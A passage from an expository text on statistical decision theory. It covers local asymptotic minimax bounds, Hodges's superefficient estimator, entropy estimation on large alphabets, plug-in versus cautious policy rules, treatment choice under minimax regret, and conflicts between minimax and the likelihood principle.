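where Δ depends on the data and is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance I when θ₀ is true. The number I is the *Fisher information* at θ₀, a measure of how sharply one observation distinguishes nearby parameter values. A single measurement from a normal distribution with mean h and variance 1/I has a likelihood ratio of exactly this form. Lucien Le Cam called models with this property *locally asymptotically normal*.

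In that limiting problem, the measurement itself is the minimax estimate of h, with a risk of 1/I. The corresponding result for the original problem is the local asymptotic minimax theorem. For any sequence of estimates Tₙ,

lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) max n·E[(Tₙ − θ)²] ≥ 1/I,

where the maximum is over all θ within c/√n of θ₀. Multiplying by n keeps the risk from vanishing as the sample grows. Under mild further conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate attains the bound, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case risk in the limit. The theorem also covers other symmetric losses that increase with the size of the error.

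Strasser (1978), in *Global Asymptotic Properties of Risk Functions in Estimation*, traces the local bound to Le Cam's 1953 work and credits Jaroslav Hájek with proving it under weak conditions in 1972.

Local and ordinary minimax are different criteria, as estimating a treatment's recovery rate θ from n patients shows. The Fisher information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the local bound at θ₀ = 0.2 is 0.16. The maximum likelihood estimate, the share of patients who recover, attains this bound. The minimax estimate of Hodges and Lehmann has the same risk at every θ, and n times that risk approaches 0.25, so it fails the local criterion at 0.2. Maximum likelihood meets the local criterion at every θ strictly between 0 and 1 but is not minimax at any sample size. Li (2026), in *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, quotes Hirano and Porter on the general point that neither property implies the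 other.

Li also found that statisticians use two versions of the local criterion. When the worst-case risk does not converge as n grows, the classical bound uses the lowest value to which it keeps returning, while proofs that an estimate attains the bound often use the highest. An estimate that equals the sample mean when n is a power of 10, and the sample mean plus C/√n otherwise, is optimal by the first version for any C, but its risk by the second is 1 + C². Li recommends the second version because an estimate that works only at a few sample sizes is of little use. The sample mean attains the bound under both.

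Maximum likelihood can fail even when the model has some smoothness. In Beran's example, a patient is exposed to an infection at an unknown time γ and shows symptoms at time x, where log(x − γ) is normal with unknown mean and variance. The model is locally asymptotically normal, but the likelihood can grow without bound as γ approaches the earliest observation. Le Cam's *one-step estimator*, which uses the likelihood to correct a rough estimate once, is still efficient.

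### Why a single parameter value is not enough

One might hope for a simpler theorem, that no estimate has a lower limiting risk than maximum likelihood at any θ. This was part of what Beran calls Fisher's program, and it is false. In the early 1950s Joseph Hodges constructed a counterexample for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. In its simplest form:

- If the sample mean is at least n^(−1/4) away from zero, use the sample mean.
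- Otherwise, estimate θ as exactly 0.

If θ is not zero, the sample mean eventually stays outside the cutoff and Hodges's estimate behaves like maximum likelihood, so n times its risk approaches 1. If θ = 0, the sample mean almost always falls inside the cutoff, because its standard error, 1/√n, is much smaller than the cutoff. In that case, n times the risk approaches 0. Statisticians call an estimate *superefficient* at a value of θ where it beats the bound.

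For each fixed θ, Hodges's estimate is never worse than maximum likelihood in the limit, and it is better at θ = 0. At any actual sample size, however, it is much worse for some values of θ close to zero. With 10,000 observations, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If θ = 0.05, the estimate is almost certainly 0, which gives a squared error of 0.0025. This is 25 times the risk of maximum likelihood, which is 0.0001. At the worst θ, the risk of Hodges's estimate is 5.6 times that of maximum likelihood for 100 observations, about 69 times for 10,000, and nearly 860 times for a million.

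The limit at a fixed θ doesn't reveal how poorly Hodges's estimate performs near zero, because the region of high risk moves towards zero as n grows and every fixed nonzero θ eventually lies outside it. The local criterion uses the maximum of n times the risk over a neighbourhood of size c/√n, which also shrinks towards zero. At θ = h/√n, Hodges's estimate is almost always 0 when n is large, so n times its risk is close to h². The maximum is therefore about c², which has no upper limit as c grows.

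Ignoring the labels in the running example has a similar effect on regret. Near θ = 0.5, acting on an estimate that is wrong by e adds about 0.48e² to the risk. With n labels, the maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of about 0.25/n, so its regret is about 0.121/n. The rule that uses only the sign of x has no regret at θ = 0.5, but when θ differs from 0.5 by e, its regret is about 0.48e² regardless of the number of labels. With 100 labels, ignoring them gives lower regret only if θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and this interval shrinks as the number of labels grows.

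Maximum likelihood therefore agrees with minimax regret in this example when n is large, but never with minimax applied to risk. The largest regret of maximum likelihood over Θ is about 0.121/n, and by the local bound no strategy can improve on this in the limit.

Superefficiency is not always harmful. Le Cam and Bahadur showed that the values at which it occurs have total length (or volume) zero, but Beran warns against dismissing them for that reason. With three or more means, the James–Stein estimate is superefficient at zero and has lower risk than maximum likelihood everywhere. The local criterion does not distinguish the two estimates, because both attain the bound. Beran shows that it does distinguish them if the neighbourhood grows with the number of means. For means whose average square, multiplied by n, is at most b², the lowest possible worst-case risk per mean approaches b²/(1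 + b²) as the number of means grows. The James–Stein estimate attains this limit, while the risk per mean of maximum likelihood stays at 1.

### When the model grows with the sample

The large-sample theorem keeps the model fixed while n increases. If the number of unknown quantities is comparable with the number of observations, maximum likelihood can be far from minimax. The entropy of a distribution over k categories is a well-studied case. It is defined as

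H = Σ pⱼ · ln(1/pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of category j. It measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 when one category is certain to ln k when all are equally likely.

The maximum likelihood method replaces each pⱼ with its observed share. For a fixed k and a large n, this plug-in estimate is efficient and locally minimax. But it is too low on average, because random variation makes the observed shares more uneven than the probabilities, and unseen categories contribute nothing. The bias is about −(k − 1)/(2n) when n is large compared with k.

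Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely categories, so the true entropy is 9.21. With 10,000 observations, the plug-in estimate averages about 8.64. With 1,000, it averages about 6.84, and it could not exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91, even if every observation fell in a different category.

*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014) compares the largest expected squared error of the plug-in estimate with the smallest that any estimate can achieve. Up to constant factors, the two errors are:

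| | Largest expected squared error | Observations needed for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in maximum likelihood | (k/n)² + (ln k)²/n | k |
| Minimax | (k/(n·ln k))² + (ln k)²/n | k/ln k |

The first term in each error is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The plug-in estimate matches the minimax rate only when n is at least of the order of k²/(ln k)². For 10,000 categories, that is roughly a million observations, ignoring the constant. According to *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy* (2015), a minimax estimate with n observations performs essentially like maximum likelihood with n·ln n.

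One remedy adds back the bias, estimated from the number of categories that appear in the sample. In the example with 10,000 observations, about 6,320 categories appear, so the correction is 0.32. This raises the average from 8.64 to 8.95, which is still too low. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) attributes the failure of such corrections to the unseen categories, which cause most of the bias when the number of categories is large, unknown or infinite.

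No unbiased estimate of entropy exists, but one does exist for any polynomial in the probabilities of degree at most n. To correct the bias, Wu and Yang therefore replace the entropy function for rare categories with the polynomial that fits it best, and estimate that polynomial. A higher degree reduces the bias but increases the variance, so they choose the degree to balance the two. They use the same idea to prove that no method can do better. The proof uses two priors that agree on so many moments that they are hard to tell apart using the data, although they imply quite different entropies.

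This example also shows why estimating the parameter well differs from estimating a function of it well. Learning all k probabilities to a fixed overall accuracy takes a number of observations proportional to k. Their entropy is a single number, and a method that estimates it directly needs fewer observations.

### When the model is wrong

All the results so far assume that some θ in Θ describes how the data arise. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, extend the local minimax theorem to a researcher who doubts this. For each θ the model gives a distribution Q_θ, but the data may come from another distribution, P. They judge an estimate by the largest value, over all θ and all permitted P, of

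expected loss under P − λ·KL(P‖Q_θ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the model. A large λ means that the researcher trusts the model, since any departure from it carries a heavy penalty. A small λ gives more weight to distributions far from it.

Such a criterion often does not rule out maximum likelihood. If every P is permitted, the criterion is equivalent to trusting the model and replacing the loss L by exp(L/λ). For squared error, the new loss is still symmetric and increases with the size of the error, so the classical theorem applies and maximum likelihood remains optimal.

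The answer changes when the researcher trusts some features of the model more than others. Andrews and colleagues use a trial in which two teams measure the effect of a treatment, and the researcher trusts the first team more. The maximum likelihood estimate pools all the data.

- If the researcher trusts only what the model implies for the expected values of certain averages of the first team's data, pooling is still optimal under squared error.
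- If the researcher also trusts what it implies for the variances and covariances of those averages, the optimal estimate adds a correction to the pooled one. The correction is proportional to the gap between the first team's averages and the values that the pooled estimate implies.

Trusting still higher moments does not change the optimal risk any further. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using only the trusted averages instead of the full likelihood is optimal only when the researcher's distrust is extreme.

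The correction depends on λ, which is hard to choose, so the aim was to find estimates that do reasonably well for every λ. In one problem, the trusted data alone gave an estimate with twice the variance of maximum likelihood. Simple combinations of these two estimates kept the criterion to at most about 1.5 times its lowest achievable value, and much more flexible combinations did only slightly better.

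These results mainly concern small departures from the model. The divergence adds up over independent observations, so with a fixed λ, the penalty on a departure of constant size grows with the sample. Larger errors in the model can leave maximum likelihood with a regret that never vanishes. In the running example, suppose a clerk records one label in ten wrongly and the doctor does not know it. If θ = 0.95, the share of labels recorded as 1 approaches 0.86. The doctor ends up using the oracle's threshold for 0.86, with a risk of 0.050 instead of 0.040, and more labels do not reduce the difference. A doctor who knew the error rate could correct the estimate by subtracting 0.1 from the observed share and dividing by 0.8.

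## Choosing a policy from noisy estimates of its effects

In the normal means problem, the decision was itself an estimate, so a more accurate estimate was a better decision. Policymakers usually need an estimate to help them choose a policy. A central bank that wants to lower inflation needs to know how much inflation falls when the interest rate rises by one point, and then has to choose the rate. Policymakers often use a plug-in rule to make this choice.

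Montiel Olea and colleagues examine this practice for a policymaker who sets k instruments, such as interest rates or taxes, to hit m targets, such as inflation and unemployment. Each instrument changes each outcome in proportion to its setting, and the parameter θ is the table of these effects. The policymaker has an estimate X of θ that is normally distributed and correct on average, with known variances and correlations. The loss is the sum of squared misses, weighted if some targets matter more than others.

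### One instrument and one target

Suppose the policymaker wants to change one outcome by y. Setting the instrument to a changes the outcome by aθ, so the loss is (y − aθ)². The estimate X has mean θ and variance σ². For a general target y, the three rules from the section on dominance are:

- The *plug-in rule* is to choose y/X, which would hit the target exactly if X were equal to θ.
- The *do-nothing rule* is to choose 0 whatever X is.
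- The *cautious rule* is to choose yX/(X² + σ²).

The plug-in rule has infinite risk because of values of X near zero. The probability that X is within ε of zero is roughly proportional to ε, and the loss is then at least on the order of 1/ε². These values therefore add at least on the order of 1/ε to the risk, which grows without bound as ε shrinks.

The worst of these cases can be extremely rare. If θ = 4σ, X is within 0.1σ of zero only about three times in 100,000, and any limit on the size of the instrument would make the risk finite. But smaller failures are common. When θ and y are positive, the plug-in action moves the outcome the wrong way if X is negative, and overshoots by more than y if X is between 0 and θ/2. Doing nothing would be better in both cases, which together occur 31 percent of the time if θ = σ and 2.3 percent if θ = 4σ.

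Doing nothing is minimax, because every action costs y² at θ = 0.

The cautious rule is the Bayes strategy for a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every real value of θ.

1. After the policymaker sees X, the flat prior makes θ normal with mean X and variance σ².
2. The expected loss of an action a is then y² − 2ayX + a²(X² + σ²). The term a²σ² is the cost of uncertainty, and it grows with the size of the action.
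3. This expression is smallest at a = yX/(X² + σ²).

The result is the plug-in action multiplied by X²/(X² + σ²). This factor is one half when X = σ and nine tenths when X = 3σ. The three rules have the following risks.

| θ | Plug-in | Do nothing | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y² | y² | y² |
| σ | infinite | y² | 0.59y² |
| 2σ | infinite | y² | 0.14y² |
| 4σ | infinite | y² | 0.06y² |

With one target, there is therefore no reason to prefer doing nothing to the cautious rule.

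The choice of a flat prior still affects which action is best. Suppose the policymaker expects small effects and gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ². After an estimate of X = 2σ, the best action is 0.67y/σ, compared with 0.4y/σ for the cautious rule and 0.5y/σ for the plug-in rule. The action is larger because a policymaker who believes the instrument is weak has to use more of it to get the same effect.

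### Two or more targets

Now suppose that one instrument affects two outcomes and the policymaker wants to raise both by 1. The loss is (1 − aθ₁)² + (1 − aθ₂)². If θ₂ = −θ₁, the instrument raises one outcome by as much as it lowers the other, and the loss becomes

2 + 2a²θ₁².

Doing nothing (a = 0) gives a loss of 2, and any other action gives a larger loss unless θ₁ = 0. A rule whose risk never exceeds 2 must therefore choose a = 0 for practically every X. So doing nothing is the only minimax rule, however precise the estimate is. This is another example of the theorem on ignored data, and the worst case here is a useless instrument.

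Montiel Olea and colleagues prove general versions of this result:

- Doing nothing is minimax if Θ includes some θ at which no setting of the instruments helps.
- It is the only minimax rule, and is admissible, if there are at least two targets and Θ includes all sufficiently small effects.
- It is also the only minimax regret rule if there are at least two instruments as well.

The uniqueness results also require X to have a density that is positive everywhere and continuous in θ, which holds for normal errors. The second result holds under weaker conditions on Θ. With one instrument, Θ only has to include one nonzero θ at which the instrument is useless.

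Extra targets make the plug-in rule somewhat safer. Its risk is infinite at every nonzero θ if the number of targets equals the number of instruments or exceeds it by one. With more targets the risk is finite, because an instrument's estimated effects are less likely to all be near zero at once. But no single bound on the risk holds for every pattern of correlation between the errors, even if their total variance is tiny.

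### Why regret does not rescue the data

Savage proposed minimax regret to avoid conclusions like this one, but with two or more instruments it also leads to doing nothing. For example, suppose the first of two outcomes is already on target and the second should rise by 1. Instrument 1 raises the first outcome by 1 per unit, and instrument 2 raises the second by a tiny amount δ per unit.

1. An oracle sets instrument 2 to 1/δ and has no loss, so the regret of any rule here equals its risk.
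2. When δ is tiny, the data look almost exactly as they would if δ were 0. Neither instrument could then help, and any rule would have a risk of at least 1.
3. A rule that sometimes uses instrument 1 also pushes the first outcome off target, so its risk approaches a value above 1 as δ shrinks.
4. Swapping the two instruments gives the same argument against using instrument 2.

The regret of doing nothing never exceeds 1, so every other rule has a larger maximum regret. With a single instrument, doing nothing still minimises the maximum regret, but other rules may tie with it. The cautious rule ties with it when there is one target, or when there are several targets with equal weights and independent errors of equal variance.

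The earlier theorem that the largest regret goes to zero as the data improve does not apply here, because it assumes a finite Θ and a bounded loss. In the policy problem, effects can be arbitrarily close to zero and the oracle's action, 1/δ, can be arbitrarily large. However precise the estimate is, some δ is too small to detect but still valuable to an oracle.

Removing either feature is enough. If Θ is finite, its values differ by at least some minimum amount, so a precise enough estimate can tell them apart. If the instruments have a maximum setting and the effects are bounded, even an oracle gains almost nothing from a tiny δ. The largest regret of a plug-in rule that respects the maximum then goes to zero as the noise vanishes.

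The results can be very different when Θ is finite. Suppose one instrument is used to raise two outcomes by 1 each, and its effects on them are either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The two estimates have independent errors with σ = 0.5. An oracle sets a = 1 in the first case and a = 0 in the second. The maximum likelihood strategy chooses between these actions by the sign of the second estimate, which is wrong 2.3 percent of the time, and a mistake adds 2 to the loss. Its largest regret is therefore 0.046, compared with 2 for doing nothing. But doing nothing is still the only minimax rule for risk, because any chance of acting when the effects are (1, −1) raises the risk above 2.

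### What caution can cost and gain

Judging rules only by their worst case leads to inaction, so Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the cautious rule because it is never much worse than doing nothing and is often far better. In the example with two targets and independent errors of equal variance, the rule's largest risk is only 8.7 percent above the minimax risk of 2. The difference is small because a large useless effect usually produces large estimates, which lead to a small action. If the effect is small, the policymaker may act more strongly, but the action does little harm.

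The guarantees are weaker under more general conditions. They all require an estimate that is right on average, and they hold for any number of targets.

| Instruments and errors | Largest excess over the minimax risk | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One, normal errors | 10.4% | Partly numerical |
| One, symmetric errors | at most 16.9% | Proof |
| One, any errors with finite variance | at most 45.7% | Proof |
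| Two, any errors with finite variance | at most 86.6% | Proof |

Montiel Olea and colleagues obtained the 10.4 percent figure by proving that a function of six variables bounds the excess, then searching for its maximum from a million starting points. The worst case they found has almost perfectly correlated errors and effects nearly at right angles to the targets. The fully analytical proof of the 16.9 percent figure bounds the average loss over the estimates θ + z and θ − z, which are equally likely because the errors are symmetric.

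The possible gain is much larger. If the instruments can hit all the targets and their effects are strong compared with the noise, the cautious rule's risk falls towards zero, while the risk of doing nothing stays the same. As the noise vanishes, the rule's risk approaches the oracle risk at any θ where no instrument's effects can be reproduced by combining the others. Like the compromise of Hodges and Lehmann, the rule balances worst-case and average performance.

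The case for the cautious rule is weaker with many instruments. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the rule is admissible when the number of targets times the number of instruments is at most four. Mark Berliner had already shown that the plug-in rule dominates it when there is one target and five or more instruments.

### Bias and precision

The policymaker may also have to choose between estimates. Halving σ does not improve the worst-case risk of any of the three rules, because an effect half as large then creates the same difficulty. A possible bias matters much more. With one instrument, one target and y = 1, suppose the estimate could be too high or too low by a small amount ε. An effect of ε with a bias of −ε produces exactly the same data as an effect of −ε with a bias of ε. Under any rule, the average of the two risks is

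1 + ε²·E[a²].

At least one of the risks is therefore above 1 unless a is practically always 0. So even a tiny possible bias makes doing nothing the only minimax rule and the only minimax regret rule.

Montiel Olea and colleagues conclude that policymakers worried about the worst case should prefer *local projections* to short *vector autoregressions*. Local projections estimate the effect at each future date with a separate regression, which gives low bias but high variance. A vector autoregression fits one model to all the variables together. Its estimates are more precise but can be biased if the model includes too few past values.

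This advice depends heavily on judging rules by their worst case. Outside the worst case, precision is valuable. For example, halving σ from θ to θ/2 reduces the cautious rule's risk with one target from 0.59y² to 0.14y².

### An application to monetary policy

Montiel Olea and colleagues apply the rules to US monetary policy, building on work by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. The instrument is a one-off surprise change in the interest rate. The 40 targets are unemployment and inflation in each of 20 quarters. They use forecasts from 90 dates between 1980 and 2022. At the estimated effects, the cautious action is about 71 percent as large as the plug-in action.

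To compare losses, they fitted a vector autoregression to the data, treated its effects as the truth and simulated 10,000 samples. The cautious rule had the smaller loss in 49.8 percent of samples, and the median difference was essentially zero. But in the worst 1 percent of cases, the plug-in rule's extra loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. On average, the cautious rule reduced the loss by 10.2 percent of the do-nothing loss, equivalent to avoiding a miss of 0.47 percentage points in inflation or unemployment for five years.

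With 40 targets and one instrument, the plug-in rule's risk is finite, so the simulation shows that the rule's problem isn't limited to cases where its risk is infinite. But the simulated effects come from one estimated model, and the size of the reduction in risk would differ if the true effects were much stronger or weaker.

### Acting on a predicted probability

Plug-in rules are safer when a wrong action can do only limited harm. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, consider a doctor who must either monitor a tumour or remove it, without knowing whether it is malignant. Monitoring gives the patient welfare of 1 if the tumour is harmless and 0 if it is malignant. Surgery gives welfare of U, between 0 and 1, either way. Surgery is better when p, the probability of malignancy for patients like this one, exceeds 1 − U.

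With the plug-in rule, the doctor estimates p and operates if the estimate exceeds 1 − U. The regret is

|p − (1 − U)| × the probability of choosing the wrong treatment.

It can never exceed 1. Mistakes are most likely when p is near the threshold, where they do the least harm. In the policy problem, by contrast, the plug-in action changes most sharply when the estimated effect is near zero.

Without data, a doctor who must treat all similar patients alike can limit the largest regret to the smaller of U and 1 − U. A doctor who may randomise can reduce it to U(1 − U) by operating with probability U.

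Whether a small sample improves on this depends on U. With one earlier patient, the plug-in rule is to operate only if that patient's tumour was malignant. If U = 0.5, the rule's largest regret is 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for the best randomised choice without data. If U = 0.1, its largest regret is 0.2025, compared with 0.09, and the doctor needs at least three earlier patients to bring it below 0.09.

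In the running example, maximum likelihood needs two labels before its largest regret falls below the 0.118 that is possible without any.

More data do not help if the doctor uses the wrong threshold. Suppose U = 0.9 for half the patients and U = 0.1 for the other half. The right thresholds are 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, but a guideline sets 0.5 for everyone. Even if the doctor knows both probabilities exactly, the largest regret from following the guideline is 0.4, compared with 0.1 from operating on everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

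Dominitz and Manski also computed the largest regret for four equally common groups, with ten earlier patients in each. The randomised figures in this table follow from the formula U(1 − U), and the others come from their calculations.

| Method | U = 0.5 in every group | U = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No data, one treatment per group | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No data, randomised | 0.25 | 0.15 |
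| Each group's own rate, right thresholds | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Each group's own rate, best shared threshold | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Overall rate, right thresholds | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Overall rate, best shared threshold | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The plug-in rule greatly reduces the largest regret when the doctor estimates each group's rate separately and uses the right threshold for each. Using the overall rate for every group is no better than randomising without data, because a group's rate may be very different from the overall rate.

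A larger sample can increase the largest regret. With separate rates and a shared threshold, the largest regret in the last column rises from 0.18 to 0.28 when the data are unlimited. For example, suppose the doctor uses a threshold of 0.1 where the right one is 0.5, and p is 0.15. With unlimited data the doctor always operates, which is wrong. With ten patients, the doctor operates 46 percent of the time, because random error often puts the estimate at or below 0.1.

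Knowing how the probability of malignancy varies across groups can reduce the largest regret from a crude model. If the probability never falls from one group to the next, a straight-line prediction has a largest regret of 0.06 when U = 0.5, instead of 0.25. But if a characteristic varies continuously and the probability can change arbitrarily with it, data on earlier patients may provide no information about the next one. Manski cites Jörg Stoye's result that minimax regret then leads to ignoring the data, even though the loss is bounded.

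### Judging the decision instead of the estimate

Researchers often defend plug-in rules (also called as-if optimization) by citing properties of the estimate, such as consistency or approximate normality in large samples. Charles Manski objects in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* that these properties don't guarantee a good decision from a limited sample, which is what a planner needs. He proposes evaluating plug-in rules like any other strategy, by calculating their risk or regret at each possible θ.

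The policy problem supports this strongly. With one instrument and one target, X is the minimax estimate of the effect, but plugging it in gives infinite risk. The cautious rule amounts to plugging in

X + σ²/X

instead. As an estimate of θ this is terrible, with an infinite expected squared error, yet it leads to much better decisions. It is also further from zero than X, whereas methods like James and Stein's usually improve an estimate by moving it towards zero.

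In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski adds that planners should calculate risk over every state they think possible, not only those that fit the model. If all four groups of patients have the same rate of malignancy, as the model assumes, using the overall rate with U = 0.5 has a maximum regret below 0.02. If the rates can differ, the maximum regret is 0.25.

Plug-in rules can still be judged by minimax regret. Calculating the largest regret of one simple rule is much easier than finding the rule that minimizes it. Some plug-in rules also come close to the minimum, such as choosing the treatment with the better average result in common designs for medical trials.

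Policymakers may also have to use the plug-in rule because researchers give them only X, and the cautious rule requires σ as well.

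## Judging a strategy before or after the data are seen

A strategy's risk is an average over all possible data. Once the doctor knows the previous patient's diagnosis, part of that average concerns a diagnosis that did not occur. The likelihood depends only on the observed diagnosis, so a strategy with low risk can lead to an action that looks wrong for the observed data.

### The likelihood principle

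According to the *likelihood principle*, the likelihood function contains all the information the data provide about θ, so two sets of data with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about θ. Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy, who defend the principle in *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities*, cite Allan Birnbaum's 1962 result that it is equivalent to two simpler principles combined, sufficiency and conditionality. Under sufficiency, a sufficient summary of the data is as good as the data themselves. Under conditionality, only the actual observation is relevant, not others that might have occurred.

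Maximum likelihood estimation obeys the likelihood principle, and so does a Bayes strategy whose weights do not depend on how the data were collected. Minimax can violate it. Suppose Ada and Ben each want to estimate the probability θ that a coin lands heads, with squared error as the loss. Ada plans to toss the coin twice, while Ben plans to toss it until the first head. Both see tails and then heads.

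The probability of this sequence is θ(1 − θ) under either plan, so the likelihood principle requires the same estimate from both. Maximum likelihood gives ½ in each case. The minimax estimate for two tosses, from the formula of Hodges and Lehmann, is also ½. But Ben's minimax strategy is to announce ¾ if the first toss is heads and ¼ otherwise. Its risk is

θ(¾ − θ)² + (1 − θ)(¼ − θ)² = 1/16

for every θ. It is also the Bayes strategy for a prior with two thirds of its weight on θ = ¼ and one third on θ = 1, so it passes the equal-risk test. Ben therefore announces ¼, and would do the same if the first head came on the 200th toss.

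The conflict arises because the least favourable prior depends on the plan for collecting data. The prior for Ada's plan spreads its weight over all values of θ, while the prior for Ben's plan puts weight on only two, although the coin is the same. Each plan has only one minimax strategy, so no strategy that obeys the likelihood principle can be minimax under both.

A defender of minimax can reply that a guarantee is a property of a procedure, not of a single estimate. Ben's guarantee of 1/16, or 0.0625, covers every sequence that might have occurred, so it has to depend on when Ben stops. If Ben instead announces the share of heads, which is 1/N after N tosses, the expected squared error can be as high as 0.162. In *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, Cattaneo (2005) accepts that the same likelihood can come from very different problems, and that a rule that obeys the likelihood principle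 may therefore have arbitrarily bad risk in some of them.

This is a good reply for someone who sets a rule for many future cases, such as a drug regulator, but it is less convincing for someone with one sequence to interpret. A coin with θ = ¼ would begin with 199 tails less than once in 10²⁴ attempts, so an estimate of ¼ after such a sequence is absurd even if the procedure has a low risk.

### Wanting to abandon the plan

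In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study decision-makers who choose a strategy in advance and then want to depart from it. They call a criterion *dynamically consistent* if the decision-maker still finds the planned action best after seeing the data. A Bayes strategy has this property when the weights are the decision-maker's own beliefs. Minimax and minimax regret do not start from beliefs, so it is unclear what the decision-maker should prefer after seeing the data.

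Lim and Park therefore ask what someone would have to believe to be content with the planned action. A minimax or minimax regret strategy is a Bayes strategy for a least favourable prior. For each sample that can occur under that prior, a Bayes strategy minimises expected loss under the updated weights. So anyone who follows the plan acts as if they had updated the least favourable prior on the data, whether or not they believe that prior.

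In the running example, the least favourable prior for minimax has all its weight on θ = 0.5. A minimax doctor who has seen a hundred ill patients in a row still acts as if half of all patients were ill. With minimax regret, the weights do change with the label. The three equal weights on 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 become 1/30, 1/3 and 19/30 after label 1. But the doctor has no reason to think θ is one of just three values.

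Lim and Park take their main example from Jörg Stoye, who found the minimax regret strategy for trials in which a fair coin decides each patient's treatment. Each patient who recovers on the new treatment or fails to recover on the old one counts as a vote for the new treatment. Every other patient counts as a vote for the old treatment. The strategy is to choose the treatment with more votes, or to toss a coin if there is a tie.

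Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 551, so the strategy is to keep the old treatment, even though the recovery rates differ by 44 percentage points, about 23 standard errors.

Every least favourable prior for a trial of this size has all its weight on recovery rates that differ by about 2.3 percentage points. Regret is the difference between the rates times the probability of choosing the worse treatment. A tiny difference causes little regret and a large one rarely leads to a mistake, so regret is largest at an intermediate difference. With a prior of this kind, the posterior also has all its weight on differences of about 2.3 points, whatever the data. To defend keeping the old treatment, one would have to believe that the rates differ by only about 2.3 points after observing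 a difference of 44 points.

A fair coin would practically never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. That is why the strategy can have the best possible guarantee and still do so badly here. For the same reason, someone who wants the guarantee can replace the absurd decision for such lopsided samples with almost no effect on the strategy's largest regret.

Milder conflicts occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalysed an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Half of them learned how many other men supported women working outside the home, and all could then sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The votes are 22 for providing the information and 24 against, although a one-sided test favours providing it (p = 0.041).

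Lim and Park found 18 subgroups in which the minimax regret strategy withheld the information but a test at the 10 percent level supported providing it. Only two of these passed at the 5 percent level. Since they searched many overlapping subgroups, some would pass such a test by chance, so the 18 cases are weaker evidence against minimax regret than they may seem.

### Planning for what one will want later

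Lim and Park propose two criteria that avoid such conflicts. The decision-maker first chooses a set Q(z) of priors on θ to use after seeing data z, and weights μ(z) on the possible data. The strategy then minimises

Σ μ(z) · max E[loss of δ(z)], with the maximum over the priors in Q(z),

where E is the expected value under one of those priors. The other criterion has regret in place of loss. Each z has its own term in the sum, so the best plan is simply the best action for each z, and seeing z gives no reason to change it. If the decision-maker is free to choose any action for each z, the weights μ(z) do not affect the choice.

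One axiom behind the version with losses is that if two strategies differ only for one possible z, the comparison between them should not depend on what they prescribe for any other z. Minimax violates this axiom because the θ with the highest risk depends on the whole strategy.

The set Q(z) can be formed without updating a prior. Lim and Park use all priors on a confidence interval, so the criterion becomes a form of as-if optimisation with a set of values instead of a single estimate. In the trial with 1,100 patients, minimising the largest regret over a symmetric interval for the difference in recovery rates means choosing the new treatment, because its observed rate is higher.

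It is hard to decide how wide to make the set. In the running example, suppose the doctor sees label 1 and then chooses the threshold c to minimise the largest regret over all values of θ whose likelihood is at least 13.5 percent of the maximum. These values run from 0.13 to 0.95, and c is about 0.11. If the doctor keeps only values with at least half the maximum likelihood, c rises to about 0.51. The choice of cutoff therefore matters as much as the choice of a prior might.

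Dynamic consistency in this form is also a weak requirement, because the sets Q(z) can come from any procedure for choosing an action after the data are seen. If Q(z) contains only the maximum likelihood estimate, the criterion gives the maximum likelihood strategy, with c = 1.47. The doctor would never want to abandon that plan, even though its risk is higher at every θ than that of the rule with c = 1.13.

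### Weighting each loss by its likelihood

Cattaneo's own proposal uses every value of θ and needs neither a prior nor a cutoff. Let λ(θ) be the relative likelihood of θ, which is its likelihood divided by the maximum. After seeing the data, the decision-maker chooses the action d that minimises

max λ(θ) · L(θ, d), with the maximum over all θ in Θ,

where L(θ, d) is the loss from d when θ is true. A value of θ with a low likelihood can still determine the choice, but only if the loss there is high enough to make up for it.

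In the running example, suppose the doctor has seen label 1 but not the signal, and must choose a threshold −c.

1. The relative likelihood of θ is θ/0.95.
2. The loss is the probability of an error with this threshold, θ·Φ(−1 − c) + (1 − θ)·Φ(c − 1).
3. Write A for Φ(−1 − c) and B for Φ(c − 1). Apart from the constant 0.95, the product is θ²A + θ(1 − θ)B. If c is about 0.4, this is largest at θ = B/(2(B − A)).
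4. At c = 0.41, the largest value is at θ ≈ 0.696. An oracle who knew that θ was 0.696 would use the threshold −0.41, so no other threshold has a smaller product at that θ. This is a saddle point, and c ≈ 0.41 is the solution.

After label 1, the doctor therefore acts as if θ were about 0.70 instead of 0.95. In every column, the resulting rule's value is between those of the rule that is best on average and the minimax regret rule.

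| Rule | c | Largest risk | Largest regret | Average risk, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes for equal weights | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| Likelihood-weighted loss | 0.41 | 0.179 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Minimax regret | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.161 |

The rule is also admissible, because it is the only Bayes strategy for the prior that puts half its weight on θ = 0.19 and half on θ = 0.81.

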